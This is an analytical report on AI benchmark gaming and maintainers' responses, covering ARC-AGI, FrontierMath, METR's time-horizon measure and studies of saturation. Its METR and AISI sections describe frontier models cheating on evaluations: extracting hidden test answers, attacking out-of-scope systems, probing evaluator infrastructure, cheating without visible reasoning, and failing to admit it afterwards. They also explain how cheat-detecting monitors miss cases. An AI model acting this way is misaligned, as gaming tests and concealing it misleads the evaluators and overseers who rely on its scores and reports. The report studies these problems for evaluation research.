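It is debatable whether such practice counts as gaming, as it is with arithmetic problems. ARC-AGI is a special case because its designers wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for. After such practice, a high score still shows that a model can solve puzzles of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar kinds. Chollet and colleagues accept that recent models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they know, and consider this real progress.

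High scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't seem to depend on leaked puzzles. In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private puzzles in an offline test, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85%. ARC Prize doesn't send these puzzles to model companies, so a leak from the semi-private set can't easily explain the scores. The best commercial model is less than five points higher on the semi-private set. Practice with the format could still have helped everyone.

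ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats a narrowing gap as a sign that the semi-private puzzles may have been exposed. This check would miss overfitting to the format, which raises both scores. The gap will also narrow without a leak when models approach 100% on both sets. For ARC-AGI-3, it isn't clear which score should be higher. The testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* had called the public games easier by design to explain why the model scored 4.9% on them and 1.4% on the semi-private games.

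New puzzles in the old format would not have solved the problem, so changing the format was the right response. But only about half a year after the new format launched, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and at one setting it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar games, or developers may have trained them on similar ones. ARC Prize sees the result as meaningful progress but doesn't call the model generally intelligent.

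### FrontierMath: a benchmark that a competitor owned

Epoch AI, a research organization, hired mathematicians to write the problems for FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and used its FrontierMath score as evidence of a breakthrough. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft write that the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement.

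According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results. It acknowledged that it had not been clear enough about OpenAI's role, which had raised concerns among the people who wrote the problems.

In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that its contract had limited what it could disclose, but that it should have insisted on openness with its contributors. It added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI promised to try to tell contributors to future projects at the outset about funding, data access, and how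 others would use the data.

The holdout set was supposed to let Epoch AI check OpenAI's scores independently, but *bruce's Shortform* pointed out in January 2025 that the set did not exist yet. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score, which had already made headlines, until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

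A company that promises not to train on the problems could still benefit from them. It could test several versions of a model on the problems and release the best one, or look for training material on the same topics. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders have no way to confirm this.

The most direct test would be to compare a model's score on the holdout with its score on the problems OpenAI could read, but this would detect only a large advantage. Epoch AI planned a holdout of 50 problems. If the other 250 were equally hard and a model could solve a quarter of each set, the gap would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI was also due to receive the text of the holdout problems, without the solutions. Withholding the solutions protects the holdout less as models improve, because a company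 with a strong model can work out many of the answers itself.

By September 2026, FrontierMath had little left to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest group of problems, and describes this as the ceiling. A score that high leaves little room for much weaker performance on held-out problems. If a sixth of the problems counted in the score were held out, and all the model's mistakes were among them, it would still have solved 88% of the held-out problems. OpenAI also says the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is better evidence of ability than any test with known answers. The dispute over access matters more for o3, which scored much lower and had fewer achievements outside the test.

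ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies too, but its policy gives donors no special access to hidden puzzles. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it.

### How testing a model exposes the questions

Even a maintainer that takes no money from AI companies has to show them its questions. With a closed model, whose developer won't release the weights, a test works as follows:

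1. The maintainer sends each question over the internet to the developer's computers.
2. Those computers must have the question in readable form, or the model couldn't answer it.
3. The developer can store the question and the model's reply.
4. Someone at the company could then work out the answer and train on it, or the stored text could end up in training data by accident.

The maintainer can't observe the last two steps. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this kind of testing with school exams. A pupil remembers only some of the questions and can't easily pass them on to many others, whereas a company's computers can store every word. Each retest gives the company another chance to record the questions.

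ARC Prize therefore requires companies to agree not to retain its puzzles. It also keeps web search off, because a model could leak a puzzle by searching for it. But a company may have good reasons to keep records. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the policy overrode existing no-retention agreements and that customers couldn't opt out.

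ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that with the next version, Anthropic introduced a new system under which it promises customers the same privacy as if it retained no data. ARC Prize's results page now has scores for Fable 5 on the two older versions of the benchmark, but none on ARC-AGI-3.

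ARC Prize was right to refuse, since it can't take back a puzzle once a company has it. But because it refused, people choosing a model had no verified ARC score for one of the strongest models when they most wanted it.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No-retention agreement | Storage of the questions, if the company complies | Outsiders can't check compliance, and the company can change its terms |
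| Trusted host | Any contact between the developer and the questions | The developer must hand over its model |
| Single use | Reuse of recorded questions in later tests | Every test needs new questions |
| Questions written after the model is fixed | Any earlier leak | Results come later, with less time to check the questions |

A no-retention agreement is the cheapest remedy in the table and the only one that lets a maintainer test closed models repeatedly on the same questions. It probably prevents accidental retention, because an honest company will set up its systems to delete the data, but it does very little to stop a dishonest company from keeping it.

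A trusted host is a neutral organization that runs the model on its own machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face recognition products on data that it withholds from vendors during the test and often afterward. Kaggle runs the entries in ARC Prize's contest, but only systems that fit on its hardware and whose makers will publish them. Developers of leading commercial models have much more to lose than these entrants if their weights leak.

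Using each puzzle set only once would be expensive at the current pace of model releases. ARC Prize's results page has 38 entries from June 9 to November 20, 2026. A new set of 120 puzzles for each entry would have required 4,560 puzzles, and people would have had to test them all first. Scores would also be harder to compare. If two models can each solve 90% of such puzzles, their scores on different sets of 120 will typically differ by about 4 points by chance. GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 are only 2 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. As a compromise, ARC Prize uses each set many times and replaces it with a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

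If the maintainer writes the questions after the developer has frozen the model, the model's training data cannot contain them. But once the maintainer sends them to a company, later models could be trained on them. To keep a ranking going, the maintainer would have to write new questions for each round, which has the same drawbacks as single use.

None of these remedies prevents overfitting to a format. To prevent that, the maintainer has to change the kind of question.

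### Checking questions that nobody can see

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outside reviewers discovered many of SWE-bench's faulty tasks because they could read them, but readers of OpenAI's announcement couldn't see how hard FrontierMath's problems were. Glazer said, in a statement relayed by bruce, that only some were at the frontier of research, while others were closer to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A low or middling score means something very different depending on which of these a model has solved.

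ARC Prize makes up for some of this by testing its puzzles on ordinary people. If several of them independently find the same answer, the puzzle is probably sound, even if outsiders never see it. This is harder to do with research mathematics because few people can solve the problems. ARC Prize also has three academics review its policy and methods, though they don't check every result.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions private while publishing the design: what the test is meant to measure, how the maintainer scores it, and the evidence that it works. They point to the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publisher keeps live questions secret but releases studies of how well scores predict university grades. Publishing the design would help outsiders judge whether a benchmark measures something useful, but it would not have exposed SWE-bench's worst tasks, whose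 faults lay in the details of individual tests. It also tells developers what to practice. Models learned the format of ARC-AGI, which follows the proposal fairly closely by hiding its puzzles and documenting its format well.

Wohnig and colleagues suggest a way for outsiders to check the questions after a test. Beforehand, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of the questions and answers, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Afterwards, it reveals a random sample, and anyone can confirm that these are the original questions and look for errors. The maintainer can't reuse the revealed questions, so this works best for a set that is about to lose its value. ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set is a good candidate because several companies' models now score exactly 98.5% on it. Publishing the set would let outsiders see whether the remaining 1.5% of the puzzles are hard or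 wrong.

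## METR's time horizon: counting cheating as failure

ARC Prize and Epoch AI hide their questions so that developers can't prepare a model for them. METR, the nonprofit that had software maintainers review AI-written patches, also keeps about 85% of its tasks private. But a model can still cheat while working on a task. In June 2026 METR tested an OpenAI model that cheated so often that its score was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

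### What the time horizon measures

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually several times less.

To find the human times, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and averages their successful attempts. For the others it relies on estimates. The model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

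P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 were about 12 hours at 50% reliability and about 70 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour one.

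Real results vary more among tasks of similar length than the curve shows. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Forecasters like the measure because hours of human work are easier to interpret than a percentage on a test, and because the horizon has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. The group behind the AI 2027 scenario called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*. Labs have mixed incentives because a long horizon is good publicity but can also be evidence that a model is capable enough to be dangerous. METR prioritizes evaluations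 that people use to assess such risks.

### The January 2026 revision

Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, so they were becoming too easy. In January 2026, METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR changed or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to exploit, raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, and expanded the whole suite from 170 tasks to 228.

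METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already described the new suite as "nearly saturated" despite its extra headroom. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

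The estimate becomes fragile long before a model passes every task. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. For a strong model, nearly all the tasks are shorter, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on results far from the 50% point. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones, because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve and moved its 50% point toward longer tasks.

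The choice of tasks matters as much. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours and 11 minutes instead of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public research-engineering tasks of a kind the model was generally good at. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can move the result a lot. This seems more likely than contamination, because Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks.

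### How METR scores a run with cheating

METR reported in June 2025 that frontier models were increasingly trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. It counts exploiting a fault in the test environment as cheating, along with using a strategy that the task forbids. METR collects around 1,000 runs per model. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs and settle the scores. Under METR's standard rule, a cheating attempt counts as a failure.

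When cheating is rare, the rule hardly affects the estimate. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested for OpenAI before release, cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
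|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

A small hypothetical case shows how the rules can produce such different answers. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It passes six honestly, fails six honestly and cheats on eight. Suppose also that it would have solved two of those eight if there had been no way to cheat. The last column below shows the horizon that each success rate would imply if β were 0.6, as for Opus 4.6:

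| Treatment of the eight cheating attempts | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 hours |
| Leave out | 6 of 12 (50%) | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 66 hours |
| What the model could really do | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 hours |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly. This is often wrong. On SWE-bench Pro, models could solve most of the tasks unaided, even where they had copied the repair. The rule therefore tends to underestimate ability. But the estimate can also be too high, because cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success, and because scoring a cheated run on a very easy task as a failure can flatten the curve and raise the estimated horizon, as ordinary failures did for Opus 4.6.

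Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on its other attempts at tasks of that length. If it mostly cheats when it is stuck, this overestimates its ability, as in the table. If it takes any shortcut it finds, including on tasks it could solve, this can underestimate its ability. With an honest success rate of two thirds on the eight attempts, the true horizon in the example would be about 25 hours, compared with 16 when they are left out. The rule also discards data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

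Counting cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The resulting score measures how often the model passes by any means, which doesn't show how it would handle a job without a loophole. Since none of METR's tasks take people longer than 30 hours, a horizon of 270 hours comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

Closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks, as Cursor and Scale AI did with SWE-bench Pro, would be better than any of the three approaches. Evaluators could then observe what the model can do instead of assuming it. But they may not have time to do this before a release, and the model may find another loophole.

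METR's standard rule is still the most sensible of the three for a public ranking, because a developer gains nothing when its model cheats. It is less suitable for a safety assessment, where underestimating a model is the more serious mistake, because the rule errs in that direction whenever reviewers correctly identify cheating.

### What METR concluded without a reliable score

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable in software and research than the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework.

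METR justified this by citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but each is weaker than the test they replaced. The scores came from the company being evaluated, and cheating can inflate scores on other benchmarks too. The trend is a good guide to a typical new model, but it can't reveal an unusual one, and pre-release tests are most needed to find those.

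OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to review and approve the post. METR said that both sides informally understood the review to be for confidential information only, and that METR had not changed any conclusions or the tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

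By November, METR had somewhat better terms with at least one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Readers still couldn't check METR's conclusions about risk, but they learned that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them.

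### Can a model's own words reveal cheating?

The easiest ways to detect cheating would be to ask the model or to read its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined both methods in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system. The rules limit what the model may attack and how. An AI monitor checked the record of each run for actions that broke these limits.

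Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and targeting systems that weren't part of the exercise. In one test, which was impossible to solve because of a setup error, a model tried to reach AISI's own infrastructure from outside and triggered a security alert, but did no damage.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been because they misunderstood the rules. Their visible reasoning was not much better evidence, because they often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then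 did it anyway.

More capable models did not cheat more often in this study. AISI infers that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, which suggests that developers could reduce it. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating in ten categories of task, found that the rate also depends on how the task is framed, which tools the model may use, how the grader behaves and which agent software is used. METR thinks the exact wording of its instructions can affect the rate too. Cheating rates are therefore hard to compare between evaluators, and METR limited its claim about GPT-5.6 Sol to models it had run with the same software. METR also said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because the model might have learned to hide them.

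AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them. Outsiders can't verify this, and AISI can't be sure either. It estimated how much cheating its monitor missed by testing it on cases people had already found. That test reveals little about kinds of cheating that people also overlook, so AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds.

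### What it costs to read the transcripts

METR's runs for one model could in theory take about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and people have to check for cheating. As of May 2026, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It cited limited capacity as a general reason for such gaps.

A transcript of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at normal speed. Reading a thousand of them would take about 24 working years, so evaluators of long tasks have to let a model do the first reading. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, audited all 1,300 of its runs this way. An AI judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run got about 0.3 for a first step toward an exploit, such as probing the grader, and at least 0.85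 if the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Unlike a simple label of "cheating", this scale separates runs in which the model looked for a shortcut from runs whose result depends on one.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. Human reviewers then have to read 135 runs instead of 1,000, and the monitor misses ten cases of cheating. Ten false passes spread over the whole suite would do little harm, but METR's revised suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. Six attempts at each make 30 runs, and a few false passes among them could change the horizon considerably. Long tasks also have the longest transcripts, which makes cheating on them the hardest to find.

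### The November 2026 suite

METR's next revision addressed the lack of long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

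The new suite has more headroom, but its task lengths are less certain. Most of its human times are estimates, because hiring an expert for weeks to time a single task is expensive. In its analysis of the previous suite, METR calculated that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. Averaging several attempts is more accurate still.

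Errors in the human task times affect individual horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. Undetected cheating could distort the trend more. If newer models cheat more, or hide it better, their horizons will be inflated more than those of older models, and progress will look faster than it is.

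Another weakness of the trend is that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

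METR also added tasks that software can't score. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers grade them. A model can't pass such a task by exploiting an automatic grader, though it might still learn to please the people who grade it, as chatbots did on Arena. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but within a year the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". There are still few such tasks, so it is hard to establish a trend.

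Evidence from real work also suggests caution about the long horizons. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses projections from another index of model ability, so it does not directly test METR's measurements, and the gap may be unrelated to cheating. METR's automatically scored tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while an employee's request often depends on earlier conversations and on knowing what a colleague would accept.

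## Which responses restored the signal, and at what cost

No maintainer in the eight cases ran all three checks on a changed ranking: testing it with fresh questions, comparing it with a separate measure, and trying again to game it. Much of the evidence comes from outsiders who ran one check, sometimes years later.

| Case and response | Gaming it addressed | Evidence that the signal returned | How long it lasted | Main cost |
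|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and Kaggle: hidden answers, capped submissions | Tuning to repeated scores | Fresh questions: order held, but also on an ImageNet set without this protection | About a decade, until models trained on the web | Less feedback for honest teams |
| SPEC CPU: rules, review by competitors, new suites | Compilers tuned to one program | No check; machines changed places when SPEC dropped matrix300 | Nine years for the 2017 suite, with a large breach | Members' time; late rulings |
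| AlpacaEval and Arena: scores corrected for length or style | Long, heavily formatted answers | Separate measures: mixed. New attack: succeeded on AlpacaEval | Six months until that attack; eight until Arena found that tone mattered too | May penalize useful detail |
| Arena: release rules, labels, vote filters | Customized entries, selective reporting, rigged votes | No check published | Unknown | Discarded votes, so less precise scores |
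| Open LLM Leaderboard: six new tests, then closure | Contamination, spread by merging | No check; too much changed at once | Nine months | Computing; later, no free test for small developers |
| SWE-bench: repaired tasks and environments, successors | Copied and memorized fixes | Separate measure: project maintainers would reject about half of passing patches. New attempts: agents still found fixes online | Verified, 2024 to early 2026; Pro, five months with OpenAI's endorsement | Expert labor |
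| ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: private questions, new formats for ARC-AGI | Contamination, practice on the format | Fresh questions: high ARC-AGI-2 scores on puzzles that companies never received | About half a year for ARC-AGI-3 | Less scrutiny; reliance on companies' promises |
| METR: cheating counted as failure | Cheating during a run | No check; the estimate depended heavily on the counting rule | Until a model cheated very often, in June 2026 | Weeks of review; ability underestimated |

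### What each response can reach

Hiding a test's answers protects it against memorized questions but not against practice on its format. Countering that practice requires a new kind of task. Comparing scores on public questions with scores on equally hard private ones can reveal only memorization.

Correcting the metric addresses only biases that someone has measured, but it takes few resources. Maintainers can apply the correction to both old and new votes, which keeps all the models on one scale.

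Replacing the tasks restores headroom, but often only briefly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, aimed for questions on which the models of August 24, 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on the public board scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. Scores across the whole field still spanned 91 points. A benchmark can therefore run out of headroom for the leading models long before it stops being useful for choosing among cheaper ones.

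Rules can be enforced only if someone can detect violations. The ImageNet organizers could check their server's records, and SPEC's members can rerun a rival's test. But outsiders can't inspect a lab's training data, so a rule against contamination mainly affects developers who would have avoided it without the rule.

### Which effects anyone has demonstrated

A maintainer can measure a repair's effect by running the same systems on the old and new versions of a benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. The benchmark's makers had reviewed the tasks and tried to exploit them before release, yet within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports. The paper found 28 tasks that needed repair, including one that required a database file to stay identical byte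 for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.

They then ran 19 agents on both versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, so the order mostly stayed the same. On the line they fitted to the results, an agent that scored 60% before the repair would score about 64.5% after it. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, gained over 7 points more than the line predicted and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

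This is good evidence that the defects distorted close comparisons, but not that the new order predicts real work better, since both orders come from nearly the same tasks. Buchanan and colleagues also found that changing the time limit, which few people would call gaming, had a larger effect than the typical repair. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower with one agent program than with another because the slower program was running out of time, and the gap closed when they extended the limit.

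Among the eight cases, the clearest evidence also comes from running the same models twice. Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Pro and the AlpacaEval experiment with longer answers each showed that a change closed or narrowed one way to raise scores. ImageNet's submission cap, Arena's "preliminary" labels and SPEC's ban on benchmark specials plausibly helped, but nobody has compared the same leaderboard with and without them.

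It is also hard to tell how much gaming there was to remove. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale. It then compares models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that developers might optimize for with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those from random splits, so the analysis found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or strategic reporting. An average over many models can hide a few badly inflated scores, like those found with GSM1k. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every popular benchmark is heavily gamed.

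### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks to find out which features go with saturation. For each one, they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divided it by the standard error of that gap, which gives R. Their saturation index is

index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and near 0 when clear gaps separate them. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers call high or very high.

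Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. This evidence is weakened because crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be older, and older benchmarks were more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had lasted, though its first version has since saturated.

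The study suggests that maintainers shouldn't expect secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful for longer. That isn't a reason to publish the answers, since hidden data might still prevent inflated scores even if it doesn't stop scores from converging.

Regular updates don't always restore the signal either. LiveBench's maintainers keep adding new questions to limit contamination, but the benchmark had an index of 0.99, and its top models scored around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models are hard to tell apart even though they are far from a perfect score.

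They also found less saturation on larger tests, but the index partly builds this in. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models produces a lower index. To keep huge tests from dominating, the researchers treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. The choice matters a great deal for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%:

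| Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| √500, about 22 | 3.4 points | 0.30 | 0.92 (very high) |
| All 500 | 0.7 points | 1.40 | 0.14 (low) |

When the researchers varied their settings, the order of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. But only 18% to 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more robust than the headline finding that nearly half are saturated.

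### How many tasks a developer must train on

A developer may be able to top a leaderboard by gaming only a few of its tasks, even though maintainers often average many tasks in the hope that nobody can game them all. Under an ordinary average, the most efficient strategy is to train on the tasks where the model has the most points to gain until it makes up its total deficit. Suppose a model averages 65 on MMLU's 57 subjects and the leader averages 70, which puts the model 285 points behind in total. If it scores 40 on each of its five worst subjects, perfect scores there would add 300 points and put it in first place.

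Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum number of tasks for every model on two suites, MMLU with 22 models and BIG-Bench Hard with 4,507:

| Way of combining scores | MMLU, median (of 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard, median (of 24 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard models that need at most five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 | 13 | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 0.33% |
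| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 0.49% |

Under pairwise majority, a model ranks first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

The medians describe typical models, most of which start far behind the leader. Models near the top need less improvement to lead, and their developers have more reason to cheat. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could lead under the ordinary average after training on at most five subjects. Under mean win rate, only one model (5%) could, and it must be the existing leader, which needs no extra training. Mean win rate was less clearly the best protection near the top of BIG-Bench Hard, where pairwise majority allowed slightly fewer models to lead.

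All these counts assume that training on a task gives a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. A real developer would usually have to train on more tasks, so the counts are a worst case for the maintainer.

Changing the scoring formula takes almost no computing, but it has drawbacks. Stanford's HELM leaderboard originally used mean win rate. Its maintainers switched to average scores in the 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, because win rates depended on which other models were present and were sensitive to small differences in score. Average scores are easier to interpret but offer less protection against gaming.

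A maintainer could also keep the task weights uncertain. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, so developers have to spread effort over several measures. This can work better than announcing the weights if developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does. Outsiders could still check the ranking if the maintainer published the weights afterward.

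### Equal practice before the test

No maintainer in the eight cases tried to make models equally prepared. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) takes this approach, training every model on the same practice examples for a benchmark before testing it. This reduces the advantage of a model whose developer has already trained it on similar questions.

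They applied the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and measured how well the model rankings agreed for each pair of benchmarks. Practice raised the average Kendall's tau from 0.52 to 0.76 and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently without practice and 12% with it. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

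Rankings can agree with each other and still be wrong, so agreement with a separate measure is more convincing. One such test measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, published after their release. Agreement between this ranking and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when the models had practiced for both. Among models without instruction training, text prediction before any practice also agreed well with benchmark results after practice (0.78), which makes it less likely that the practice itself created the agreement.

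However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger models generally do better on everything once all have been trained for the test, so rankings agree more easily. Agreement might be much lower among a few leading models of similar strength, where disputes about leaderboards usually arise.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) also makes a theoretical case for equal practice. It treats benchmarking as a game in which the maintainer picks the test procedure and developers then decide how much to spend on raising their scores. The paper proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own spending. With equal practice, under mild conditions, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This explains why the method could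 work, but it doesn't show that real developers would respond as the theory predicts.

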